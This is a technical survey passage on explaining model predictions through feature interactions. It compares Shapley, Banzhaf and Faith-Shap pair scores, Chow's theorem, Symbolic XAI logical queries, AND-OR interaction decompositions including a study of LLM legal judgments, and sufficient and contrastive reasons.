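For a rule that is true when at least k of 11 features are present, every Shapley value is 1/11, whatever k is. Because the rule treats all features alike, most terms in the SII average cancel, leaving the effect of adding the last feature minus the effect of adding the first, all divided by 10. Both effects are zero for every k from 2 to 10, so SII gives every pair a score of zero both for "at least 2", which is almost an OR, and for "at least 10", which is almost an AND. Shapley-Taylor gives the same pair scores for all the rules from "at least 2" to AND. Faith-Shap distinguishes all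 the rules, because its pair score, (2k − 12)/220, is different for every k.

Its zero for "at least 6" is one case of a more general result. SII, the Banzhaf interaction index and order-2 Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero in any vote that passes with more than half of an odd total weight, whatever the voters' individual weights. Exactly one of any two complementary groups wins such a vote, so swapping the present and absent features reverses the result. The pair difference for i and j in a context S is therefore equal in size and opposite in sign to their difference in the context that contains all features outside S except i and j. All three scores weight these two contexts equally, so the differences cancel.

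The same holds for any rule that reverses its output in this way. On ten features, 2^511 true/false rules do so. Each of these rules has 45 pair scores, all zero, so only the ten single-feature scores can distinguish them.

### Fifty-five scores and 1,023 values

With ten features, an order-2 explanation has 10 single scores and 45 pair scores, while v has 1,023 unknown values. If the outputs can be any real numbers, v can change in 968 independent directions without changing any of the 55 scores.

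This count does not settle the case of true/false rules, where each unknown is 0 or 1, because a single real number could in principle encode 1,023 such digits. *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions* (Chen, 2026) settles it by counting the different values the scores can take. The argument uses Fourier coefficients, which for sets of up to two features carry the same information as the mean of v, the Banzhaf values and the Banzhaf pair scores. For ten features, each coefficient comes from a sum of 1,024 terms, each 1 or −1, so it has at most 1,025 possible values. The 56 coefficients therefore allow at most 1,025^56, or about 2^560, different explanations. There are 2^1,024 rules, so fewer than one in 2^463 can have an explanation that no other rule shares.

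The argument also applies to Shapley values and SII. With ten features, these scores are all multiples of 1/2,520. A Shapley value lies between −1 and 1 and an SII pair score between −2 and 2, so there are fewer than 2^722 possible explanations for 2^1,023 rules.

Scores for larger sets eventually remove the ambiguity, since the interaction indices for sets of all sizes together determine v. On three features, one more score is enough, the index of the triple, which is −2 for majority, 4 for parity and 0 for the plain sum. But for a random true/false rule on many features, Chen proves that the required order is close to half the number of features. With 1,000 features, the bounds imply that almost all rules are still ambiguous at order 440 and almost all are unique at order 570, and an explanation of either order would contain too many scores to compute or read.

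Trained models are not random rules, and their regularities may make far fewer scores sufficient. The best-known result of this kind concerns weighted votes.

### Chow's theorem

A threshold rule gives each feature a weight and returns 1 when the weights of the present features add up to more than a threshold. AND, OR and majority are threshold rules, but XOR and parity are not. In 1961, C. K. Chow proved that n + 1 numbers are enough to distinguish a threshold rule on n features from every other true/false rule on those features. One is the mean of v over all 2^n sets. The other n are the features' Chow parameters, which *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (Bennett, De and colleagues, 2020) identifies with the Banzhaf indices of voting theory.

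For the proof, let v be a threshold rule, and let L(S) be the total weight of the features in S minus the threshold. Choose the threshold so that L(S) is never zero. Let u be any other true/false rule with the same mean and the same Banzhaf values.

1. The mean determines the sum of v over all sets. Together with the Banzhaf value of feature i, it also determines the sum of v over the sets that contain i. These sums are therefore the same for u and v.
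2. L(S) is a constant plus a weight for each feature in S. The sum of (v(S) − u(S)) × L(S) over all S therefore depends only on the differences between the sums in step 1, which are all zero.
3. Wherever v and u differ, v(S) − u(S) has the same sign as L(S). If L(S) is positive, v(S) is 1 and u(S) must be 0, and if L(S) is negative, it is the other way round.
4. No term in the sum is negative, yet the total is zero. Every term must therefore be zero, and u equals v.

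The table shows the theorem at work on three features.

| | AND | Majority | OR | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value of each feature | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Mean of v | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1/2 |

Majority and parity have the same Shapley values and the same mean, but different Banzhaf values. AND and OR have the same Banzhaf values, which is why the theorem also needs the mean. It would therefore help if software for Banzhaf scores also reported the mean, even though it isn't a score for any feature.

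The theorem identifies the rule but not necessarily the weights. In one of Bennett and colleagues' examples, two voters have 49 votes each, a third has 2, and a proposal needs 51. Any two voters can pass it, so the rule is the same as a majority vote among three equal voters. In the European Economic Community of 1957, Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium 2 each, and Luxembourg 1, with 12 of the 17 votes needed to pass a proposal. Luxembourg had a weight of 1 but a score of zero, because its vote could change the outcome only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, and their votes always added up to an even number.

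For rules outside this class, the same numbers may give almost no information. As *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (2012) points out, every parity rule on two or more features has the same Chow parameters, which here means that the mean is 1/2 and every Banzhaf value is zero. Pair scores help if the parity rule uses only two features, because that pair has a Banzhaf score of −2. With three or more, the Banzhaf pair scores are all zero as well, so an order-2 Banzhaf explanation cannot even be used to identify which features the rule uses. Shapley values do identify the features in a three-feature parity rule, giving 1/3 to each of them and zero to the rest.

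### Shapley values and the inverse problem

Shapley values have no theorem as strong as Chow's. Majority, a threshold rule, has the same Shapley values as parity, which is not a threshold rule. Different threshold rules can also share Shapley values, as AND, majority and OR do.

These three rules differ in their thresholds. With weights of 1/3 each, the threshold can be 5/6 for AND, 1/2 for majority and 1/6 for OR. Diakonikolas and Pavlou (2019) prove in *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* that if two threshold rules with the same Shapley values also have the same total weight and the same threshold, they agree on every set, except possibly where both weighted sums equal the threshold. The result also covers Banzhaf values and similar averages.

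Voting theorists have a practical interest in the reverse calculation, which finds weights and a threshold that give each council member a chosen amount of influence. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2018), in *The Inverse Shapley Value Problem*, give the first efficient algorithm for this with a proven guarantee. It applies if the desired Shapley values are approximately those of some weighted voting rule in which a tiny share of the total weight cannot decide the vote. The algorithm then finds weights and a threshold whose Shapley values are within a chosen error of the target. Its running time grows as a fixed power of the number of voters but rises steeply as the allowed error shrinks.

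The guarantee covers only the Shapley values, so the algorithm may not have found the original rule. It can also be loose. If the original weights are small whole numbers, De and colleagues guarantee that the distance between the two lists of scores is at most n^(−1/8), which is 0.42 for 1,000 voters. If all voters have equal influence, the distance from their list of scores to a list of zeros is only 0.06 on the same scale, so the guarantee barely constrains the scores for such a vote.

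The analysis does, however, show what the Shapley values lack. De and colleagues first solve an easier version of the problem, in which the algorithm receives two further numbers. They are averages over all sets except the empty and the full one, with the same weights as in the regression that produces Shapley values. The first is the average output, and the second measures how strongly the output rises with the number of features present. For three features, they carry the same information as the following quantities:

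| | AND | Majority | OR | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output for one or two features | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Output for two features minus output for one | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Together, the two numbers separate all four rules. Using them alongside the Shapley values, Chow's proof works for any threshold rule, with the regression weights replacing equal weights. The Shapley values therefore need only two more numbers to identify a threshold rule, however many features there are, far fewer than the 1,023 values of v would suggest.

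A rule can be hard to reconstruct even when the scores contain enough information to determine it. Chow's proof gives no method for finding the weights, and Diakonikolas and Pavlou prove that reconstructing a rule exactly from either Banzhaf or Shapley values is intractable under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Approximate methods exist for both, and Bennett and colleagues extend them to cases where only some features' scores are available, as in an explanation that lists only the top ten. The reconstructed rule matches the listed scores, but its scores for the unlisted features can be quite different from the true ones.

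### Does the theorem extend to pair scores?

The extension holds for Banzhaf scores. In *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs (and Algorithmic Applications)*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2018) attribute it to Jehoshua Bruck, who published it in 1990. A quadratic threshold rule assigns weights to both features and pairs of features, and returns 1 when the total weight of those present exceeds the threshold. The mean, the Banzhaf values and the Banzhaf pair scores together distinguish any such rule from all other true/false rules, and even from all other models with outputs between 0 and 1. The proof is the one above, with pair terms added to L(S).

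This class is much larger than that of ordinary threshold rules. It contains XOR, because x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 exceeds 1/2 when exactly one of the two features is present. It also contains "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)" and "exactly two of five". Parity on three features is not in the class, because its negation has the same mean and the same Banzhaf scores up to order 2. The theorem rules this out for quadratic threshold rules.

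The order-2 Faith-Banzhaf scores of Tsai and colleagues contain all the necessary numbers, because their equally weighted fit includes a score for the empty set, which replaces the mean. For majority, the empty set scores −1/4, each feature 1/2 and each pair 0. For parity, the empty set scores 1/2 and every feature and pair scores 0.

SII and Faith-Shap have no such guarantee. Majority is a threshold rule, and therefore also a quadratic one with zero weights for the pairs, yet it has the same scores as parity. Adding the ordinary mean does not help, because it is 1/2 for both. The reason is efficiency, which requires Faith-Shap to match the output exactly for the empty set and the full set. As a result, its scores lose two averages over the sets in between, which are the two numbers from the inverse Shapley problem. Adding these averages to the order-2 Faith-Shap scores again singles out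 every quadratic threshold rule. Users who want explanations that add up to the prediction could therefore keep this guarantee by including the two averages.

In practice, people estimate scores from samples, so the scores are unlikely to match exactly. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if a model's scores are close enough to those of a quadratic threshold rule, the two have nearly the same outputs on most sets. How close they must be does not depend on the number of features. However, the proof allows only an extremely small error, whose inverse grows like the Ackermann function, which outgrows any tower of exponentials of fixed height. They expect the true requirement to be much milder, but have not proved it.

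All these results also assume that the model returns a decision. The class a classifier predicts may be a threshold rule, but its probability usually isn't, so applying the theorem to the predicted class requires computing the scores from that class rather than the probability.

### Substitutes and switches in fitted models

The rules so far have been exact and the baseline fixed. *How do features act in an individual prediction* instead uses fitted models and replaces removed features with values drawn from the data. When the context weakens a feature's effect, the study tests whether the feature is redundant, meaning that other features already do the same job, or gated, meaning that one of them has switched it off.

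Its example uses two features that are each high half of the time. An OR returns 1 for three quarters of the data, so with both inputs high the pair difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. An AND returns 1 for a quarter of the data. If the first input is high and the second is low, the pair difference is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25, which is also −0.25. This is the two-feature collision from the start of the section, because a low second input acts as a "not". The n-Shapley values of order 2, which the study calls k-SII, are:

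| Case | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both inputs high | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| AND, first input high, second low | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Feature 1 has the same score in both cases, so combining its score with the pair score does not distinguish the cases. Only feature 2's score shows whether feature 2 pushes the output in the same direction or the opposite one.

The experiment used random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on functions with known logic, such as AND, OR, the maximum of two inputs, and a feature that counts only if another exceeds 0.5. A feature could be labelled redundant, gated, amplified, reversed or standalone. The table compares four ways to choose the label, with ranges across the three kinds of model.

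| Information used | Accuracy, all cases | Redundant cases | Gated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's own score and pair score | 0.49–0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus the sign of the partner's score | 0.91–0.94 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus the sign of all other features' combined score | 0.88–0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The study's own method | 0.86–0.88 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The overall accuracy of 0.5 in the first row mostly reflects the design. Half of the test cases were redundant or gated, and this version never labeled either correctly. Guessing between the two would have raised its accuracy to about 0.75. In the other rows, adding one sign that was already in the explanation resolved nearly all the redundant cases. The combined score of all the other features worked almost as well, so it was not necessary to know which one was the partner.

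Part of the remaining error on gated cases probably comes from the benchmark's labels. For example, suppose a function returns three times x1 if x2 exceeds 0.5 and zero otherwise, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its average output is 0.75. If x1 is 0.2 and x2 is low, knowing only x1 lowers the expected output to 0.3, and knowing only x2 lowers it to 0. The benchmark's label for x1 is "gated" because x2 has switched it off. But each feature also lowers the expected output by itself, so "redundant" is a reasonable description too.

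The study also labelled features in random forests trained on four real datasets. Among pairs of features with nearly the same SHAP value, 45% to 57% had different labels. Features ranked next to each other by SHAP value therefore often act in quite different ways.

The pair score alone cannot separate the OR from the switched-off AND in the first row of the table, but the single scores can, because they show whether each feature raises or lowers the output. With two features, the three scores together determine v. SII and Faith-Shap scores cannot separate majority from parity, even when the single and pair scores are read together, but one more run of the model can. When only one feature is present, a majority vote returns 0 and a parity check returns 1, whereas the Faith-Shap formula predicts 1/3 for both. With ten features, a few such runs can still expose a wrong formula, but the scores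 leave 968 directions undetermined, so these runs will rarely be enough to find the right rule.

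## Attributing predictions to logical formulas

Order-2 scores don't distinguish a majority vote from a parity check because they compress 2^d Möbius coefficients into one number per feature and one per pair. Two lines of research keep a term for every set of features and use logic to make the 2^d terms readable. In Symbolic XAI, a user writes a logical formula about the features and the method calculates a score for it. AND-OR interactions rewrite the model's output as a weighted sum of ANDs and ORs of features.

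Single-feature methods are known to do poorly on logical rules. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) tested several of these methods on models that had learned such rules and measured how often the top-ranked features were exactly the relevant ones. Shapley values succeeded in 88% of cases for AND and OR, 69% for XOR and 54% for an AND of two XORs. B-ReX was the best method on the three simpler rules, but its success rate fell from 99% for AND to 64% for the AND of two XORs.

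### Queries and their relevance

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) starts by splitting the output into one term μ(L) for every set L of features. The terms can be Möbius coefficients. They can also come from GNN-LRP, in which case μ(L) is the total relevance of all walks that visit exactly the features in L. A query is a formula that is true or false of each set L:

- A symbol for a group of features is true of L if L contains at least one of them.
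- q1 ∧ q2 ("q1 and q2") is true of L if both parts are.
- ¬q ("not q") is true of L if q is false.

The relevance of a query is the sum of the terms it selects:

R(q) = Σ over all L for which q is true of μ(L)

In the invented example "not bad", the Möbius coefficients were −0.2 for "not", −0.6 for "bad" and 1.2 for the pair. The query "not ∧ bad" therefore scores 1.2, and "¬not ∧ bad" scores −0.6. The query "not" selects the two terms that contain "not" and scores −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.0. This is the occlusion score, the drop in output when "not" is removed from the full phrase. Dividing each of these two terms by the number of features in it before adding them gives −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, the Shapley value of "not". The framework thus includes both scores, which weight the same terms differently.

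With Möbius coefficients, the relevance of "i ∧ j" is the pair difference with all other features present, and adding "∧ ¬k" gives the pair difference with feature k removed. A user can therefore query the pair difference in any single context. For example, "x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3" scores 1 for a majority vote of three, −2 for parity and 0 for a plain sum, whereas the Shapley interaction index gives all three rules the same score.

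*Towards understanding the logical reasoning of AI models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the method originated, uses the phrase "not very good" as an example. The query "not ∧ good" contributes to a negative rating, and "¬not ∧ good" counts against it. The article describes the second score as the contribution "good" would have made without "not". This description is exact for Möbius coefficients but only an estimate for walks, as in the earlier ReLU graph networks.

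A walk-based score also depends on which walks its symbol selects. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) stresses that a group's query score counts every walk that visits at least one of its nodes, while the older subgraph score counts only walks that stay inside the group. In the earlier two-node network with eight equal walks, node A has a subgraph score of 1 and a query score of 7.

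A query can reproduce the subgraph score of a set of features by requiring all other features to be absent. This keeps only the terms made up entirely of features in the set. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses such a query for sets of genes in models of gene activity in individual cells.

### AND, OR and XOR as queries

With two features I and J, the queries I ∧ J, I ∧ ¬J and ¬I ∧ J each select one term. Their scores are the three Möbius coefficients, so together they distinguish all rules on two features. The last two rows of the table show compound queries, which add up several terms.

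| Query | AND model | OR model | XOR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I ∧ J | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| I ∧ ¬J | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬I ∧ J | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| I or J | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one of I and J | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The query "I or J" gets the same score for the AND and OR models and scores zero for the XOR model. "Exactly one" defines XOR, but it also scores 2 for the OR model. It is the highest-scoring query for the OR model, even though that model also returns 1 when both features are present.

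The mismatch arises because a query selects terms, while a rule describes outputs. In the OR model, the term for {I, J} is −1 even though the output for {I, J} is 1, because the two single-feature terms add up to 2 and the total must be 1. A query that leaves out this negative term gets a higher score. The effect grows quickly with the number of features. In an OR of ten features, every set of odd size has a coefficient of 1 and every nonempty set of even size has −1. The highest-scoring query is therefore "an odd number of features", which defines parity rather than OR and has a relevance of 512 for an output of 1.

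Relevance doesn't follow logical implication either. "I ∧ ¬J" implies "I", yet in the OR model "I ∧ ¬J" scores 1 and "I" scores 0.

### What functional completeness guarantees

AND and NOT are functionally complete, meaning that they can express every logical formula, including OR and XOR. *Towards Symbolic XAI* claims this property for its queries, and *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* repeats the claim that a method can score any formula once it defines relevance for AND and NOT.

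The claim is correct for selecting terms. For any set L, a query that requires every feature in L to be present and every other feature to be absent selects only μ(L). Joining such queries with "or", which can be written using AND and NOT, selects any collection of terms. With enough queries, a user can therefore recover every Möbius coefficient, and from these every output of the model.

However, this claim is about the language, and it would hold even for a model that follows no short rule. BIFOLD's article goes further and describes the extracted formulas as directly reflecting the model's "internal workings". The OR example shows that this is not true in general, even with exact coefficients. To find out whether a model follows a rule, one has to compare the rule's truth table with the outputs v(S). For two features, the formula "I or J" matches the OR model's outputs exactly, but the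 formula's relevance can't distinguish that model from an AND model.

### Searching for a formula

Users may not know which queries to ask, so *Towards Symbolic XAI* includes a search over candidate formulas. The search represents each formula as a list with a 1 for every set the formula selects and a 0 for every other set. It then calculates the correlation between this list and the list of terms μ(L), optionally weighting the sets differently, and returns the formula with the highest correlation. This favors formulas that select the large terms and leave out the small and negative ones.

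For an AND of two features, the terms for {I}, {J} and {I, J} are 0, 0 and 1. The query I ∧ J has the list 0, 0, 1, which correlates perfectly with these terms, so the search finds the right rule. For an OR, the terms are 1, 1 and −1, and for an XOR they are 1, 1 and −2. The query "exactly one" has the list 1, 1, 0, which correlates perfectly with both. If this query is among the candidates, the search reports XOR for both models. Reweighting the sets doesn't help, because the correlation is already perfect.

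The number of sets also limits the search, and the 2024 paper only uses sets of up to four features. A text of 20 words has 6,195 sets of up to four words, but over a million sets of all sizes. With Möbius coefficients, this cap completely misses an AND of five words, since all its smaller coefficients are zero. The problem is worse for an OR of many words. With ten words, the coefficients up to size four add up to 10 − 45 + 120 − 210 = −125, although the output is 1, because the larger terms that would correct the total are missing. A simple check is to compare the sum of the capped terms with the prediction before reading any query.

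### Tests on text, faces and molecules

*Towards Symbolic XAI* compares Symbolic XAI with LRP and with PredDiff, an occlusion method, on two sets of 170 and 97 texts. The test, known as feature flipping, adds or removes words in the order given by each method and tracks the model's output. Symbolic XAI selects the next word at every step, while LRP and PredDiff rank all the words once, at the start.

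This difference alone can decide the result. Suppose a model adds 2 points if words 1 and 2 are both present and 1 point for word 3. Occlusion scores the words 2, 2 and 1. Removing them in that order lowers the output from 3 to 1, leaves it at 1, and then lowers it to 0. If the scores were recalculated after the first removal, word 2 would score 0 and word 3 would be removed next, so the output would reach 0 one step earlier. A fair comparison would recalculate the LRP and PredDiff scores too. Without that, an advantage for Symbolic XAI in this test is weak evidence for logical queries.

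A second experiment looks for rules in sentences of the form "A but B", where the clause after "but" usually carries the overall judgment. The query search used 36 such sentences. An accuracy comparison on 410 sentences then gave 84.63% against 84.39%. This is a difference of one correct sentence (347 against 346), which is far too small to show anything about the rule.

The framework also covers a model that recognizes facial expressions and a quantum-chemistry model of the molecule malondialdehyde. Grouping features is useful here because one symbol can stand for all the image patches around the mouth or all the atoms in a chemical group.

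Schnake, Jafari and colleagues (2025) published the journal version, which presents the method as a bridge between heatmaps and rule-based explanations. They promise a "local understanding" of the model, meaning an account of individual predictions. They also released code that includes a query search for faces and an experiment on MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations.

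### When a few interactions are enough

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has worked for several years on a different solution to the problem of too many terms. The group argues that most of the terms are close to zero in trained networks, so an explanation can list only the rest. It calls the Möbius coefficient of a set an AND interaction. In a 3D shape dataset, for example, the interaction between a motorbike's light and front wheel was usually positive.

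*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on the number of strong interactions under three conditions. Let ū(m) be the average output over all versions of the input with exactly m features present, minus the output with no features present.

1. No interaction involves more than M features, where M is smaller than the total number n.
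2. The average output ū(m) never falls as m increases.
3. Hiding features does not reduce the output too abruptly. For some constant p and all m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p × ū(m).

The number of interactions of a given size whose effects exceed a chosen threshold then grows at most like n^(p + δ), divided by the threshold and by the share of the effects that remains after positive and negative interactions cancel. The conditions concern how the model handles partly hidden inputs, so the proof applies to any architecture.

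Ren and colleagues tested this on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. They chose ten words from each sentence, which gives 1,024 subsets. The table counts interactions at least 5% as strong as the strongest one.

| Language model | Sentences that meet condition 2 | Strong interactions, average | Upper bound, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
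| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

Even the sentences that failed condition 2 had only 43 to 80 strong interactions on average, so the measurements are better evidence of sparsity than the theorem is. But these counts depend on the threshold for a strong interaction. They would leave out 900 interactions that were each 1% as strong as the strongest one, and if those all had the same sign, they would add up to nine times the strongest. Ren and colleagues report that the strength of the weak interactions falls off roughly exponentially, which makes such a large total unlikely for the models they examined.

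The three conditions do not reliably identify sparse rules. An AND of two features among ten has a single nonzero coefficient, but it violates condition 3, because its average output is zero with one feature present and 1/45 with two. An OR of nine features among ten satisfies all three conditions with M = 9, the value used in the experiments, yet it has 511 nonzero coefficients of equal size. The theorem is consistent with this example only because the conditions do not require the exponent δ to be small.

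Ren and colleagues discuss several exceptions. Parity checks and periodic functions produce many interactions, and so does random noise. The variance of the noise in the coefficient of a set S is 2^|S| times its variance in a single output, so for ten features the noise is typically 32 times as large. Another exception is an OR of many features, as when a network recognizes the sky from any one of several blue patches. Ren and colleagues suggest treating such an OR as a single concept and removing it before counting interactions.

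### Splitting the output into an AND part and an OR part

AND-OR interactions build this suggestion into the explanation. The method divides every output into two parts, v(T) = v_and(T) + v_or(T), and describes the first with ANDs and the second with ORs. With N for the set of all features, the weights are:

I_and(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v_and(T)

I_or(S) = −Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v_or(N \ T)

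The OR formula evaluates the model with the features in T removed. It is the AND formula with "present" and "absent" swapped, since an OR is false only when all its features are absent. For a two-feature OR placed entirely in the OR part, the pair gets a weight of −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1 and the single features get zero. This one OR interaction replaces the three Möbius coefficients 1, 1 and −1. For an OR of ten features, one interaction replaces 1,023 coefficients.

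The matching theorem states that these weights reproduce every output exactly:

v(T) = v(∅) + Σ over nonempty S ⊆ T of I_and(S) + Σ over all S that share a feature with T of I_or(S)

In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out that this holds however one divides v. The theorem is an algebraic identity, so a perfect match is no evidence that the chosen split is right.

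The method sets v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + γ(T) and v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − γ(T), then adjusts the numbers γ(T) to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all weights. This penalty, also used in LASSO regression, favors explanations with few nonzero weights. For an XOR of two features, the best split is OR minus AND, with weights of 1 and −1, instead of the Möbius coefficients 1, 1 and −2.

The fitting procedure also learns a small noise term for each output and removes it to limit the effect of noise (*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, 2025). The explanation then matches the cleaned outputs exactly, but no longer matches the original ones exactly.

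*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) argues that the sparsity proof extends to ORs, because they become ANDs when present and absent features are swapped. The algebra is right, but the proof's three conditions would then have to hold for the AND and OR parts separately. A trained network plausibly becomes more confident as more of the input is visible, but there is no similar reason to expect this of v_or, which is produced by the fitting.

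### Several splits for one model

Allowing ORs gives up the uniqueness of the Möbius coefficients, because there are now about twice as many weights as outputs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and illustrate it with the function

(x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3) + (x2 ∧ x3) + (x3 ∧ x4) + (x4 or x5)

One explanation consists of these three ANDs and one OR. Another replaces the OR with x4 + x5 − (x4 ∧ x5), giving six AND interactions in total. The first has the lower penalty because its absolute weights sum to 4 instead of 6.

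In other cases the penalty doesn't determine which explanation to choose. The next table shows three exact explanations of a majority vote among three features.

| Each single feature | Each pair, AND | Each pair, OR | All three, AND | All three, OR | Total absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 5 |

These three explanations and all their weighted averages have a total of 5, the lowest possible for an exact explanation. An algorithm can therefore attribute the predictions to ANDs of pairs, ORs of pairs or no pairs at all, with the same fit and the same penalty.

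The choice of penalty also matters. For a two-feature OR, penalizing the absolute values of the weights gives the intended answer, a single OR with weight 1. Penalizing squared weights gives the OR a weight of 2/3, each feature 1/3 and the AND −1/3. These weights reproduce the outputs just as well, but are hard to recognize as an OR.

The ambiguity is large in practice. Chen and colleagues explained a BERT sentiment model twice on the same sentence, changing only the starting values of γ, and found that only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions of each type overlapped. They attribute this to different local minima of the penalty. However, a sum of absolute values of linear expressions is convex, so all its local minima have the same value. If the noise terms don't change this, the two runs either found tied explanations, as in the majority example, or stopped before reaching the minimum.

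They first defend the penalty by appealing to Occam's razor, on the grounds that the simplest explanation is usually the most faithful. Since this leaves ties and doesn't take other models into account, they also look for interactions shared by several networks trained on the same task. They found that this considerably increases the overlap between networks. This is a reasonable way to filter out accidents of training, but it doesn't establish which explanation is faithful, because three networks that all compute a majority vote could share any row of the table above. It may also leave out a bad shortcut that only one network has learned, which the user would need to know about.

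### Legal judgments

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) uses AND-OR interactions to check whether language models reach correct legal judgments for acceptable reasons. It examines two general models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, and two legal ones, SaulLM and BAI-Law. All four are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The cases come from five English and Chinese datasets, with 100 per task.

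Two senior legal experts picked ten phrases from each case. A group of 16 experts and volunteers then labelled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden for the judgment. Forbidden phrases include those describing another person's actions. An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. An OR interaction counts in proportion to its share of relevant phrases. The study divides the total strength of the reliable interactions by that of all interactions, ignoring signs.

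By this measure, over half of the interactions were unreliable. In one case, Andy bites Charlie, and Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. Both legal models correctly judged Andy's offence, as assault in one legal system and intentional injury in the other, but the reliable shares were only 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. These are some of SaulLM's interactions:

| Phrases | Type | Weight | Label |
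|---|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | AND | 0.47 | Reliable |
| "bit" | AND | 0.33 | Reliable |
| "bit", "slightly injured" | OR | 0.10 | Reliable |
| "death" | AND | −1.04 | Unreliable |
| "with a shovel" | AND | 0.93 | Unreliable |
| "injuring" | AND | 0.19 | Unreliable |

The absolute values of the three unreliable weights sum to 2.16, but the weights themselves sum to 0.08 because the positive and negative ones nearly cancel. The study found such cancellation throughout, with roughly 60% or more of the interaction effects offsetting each other, and interprets it as noise in the models' judgment. In this case, the cancellation also means that Bob's actions changed the final score much less than the reliability measure suggests.

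The reliable share also depends on how the function is split into formulas. If an OR of "bit" and "with a shovel" has weight 1, half of that weight counts as reliable. The same function written with ANDs only has weights of 1 for each phrase and −1 for the pair, and the reliable share falls to one third. The exact percentages are therefore less informative than the individual phrases.

Interactions among a few phrases accounted for most of the strength, which the study presents as a challenge to the idea that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. The scores are weak evidence for this, because they measure how readily a model produces a fixed answer, not the reasoning it might write out beforehand.

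The best evidence comes from a case in which two men rob Andy after a day's work. SaulLM's score for "robbery" included an AND interaction of 0.19 for Andy's occupation, "a judge". Changing the occupation to "a volunteer" reduced an interaction between the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" from 0.22 to 0.06, and the judgment changed from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned". "A programmer" also changed the judgment, but "a lawyer" and "a policeman" did not. Because the model's answers themselves changed, they reveal a bias regardless of how one splits the output into ANDs and ORs.

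## Sufficient and contrastive reasons compared with pair scores

Several sets of AND-OR interactions can each explain the same model exactly. Another logical method avoids this ambiguity by searching for feature values that guarantee the prediction.

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction while all other features stay the same. Low income and high debt are each enough to reject the earlier loan applicant, so each is a sufficient reason. The only contrastive reason contains both, because the applicant must correct both to get the loan.

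Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason, because otherwise one could change the prediction without changing the values that guarantee it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, state that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive reason, and vice versa. A complete list of one kind therefore determines the other.

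Unlike these reasons, pair scores are averages. A single exception among a million inputs means that a set of values isn't sufficient, but it would barely change a pair score. Sufficiency must also hold for inputs that never occur in the data, such as impossible combinations of measurements. For a numerical output, the user must first decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

### How solvers find a reason

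Logic solvers are programs that search for values satisfying a list of constraints, or prove that none exist. They can find a sufficient reason in three steps:

1. Translate the model into logical constraints. Add the constraints that the features in a set S keep their values and that the prediction is different.
2. Ask the solver for an input that satisfies everything. If there is none, S guarantees the prediction.
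3. Start with all features in S and try removing each one in turn. Put a feature back if the solver finds a counterexample without it.

For a majority vote at (1, 1, 1), removing feature 1 leaves {2, 3}, which still guarantees the result. Feature 2 can't also be removed, because the solver finds the counterexample (0, 0, 1). Nor can feature 3, because of (0, 1, 0). The procedure therefore returns {2, 3} after three checks. Starting with a different feature would have returned a different pair. With d features, the procedure takes d checks, while computing exact Shapley scores requires 2^d values of v, but each check can be a hard problem.

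### Four rules at (1, 1, 1)

The next table compares sufficient and contrastive reasons with the pair scores derived earlier for a baseline of zeros. Each feature is 0 or 1.

| Rule | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons | SII, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 0 |
| OR | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} | −1/2 |
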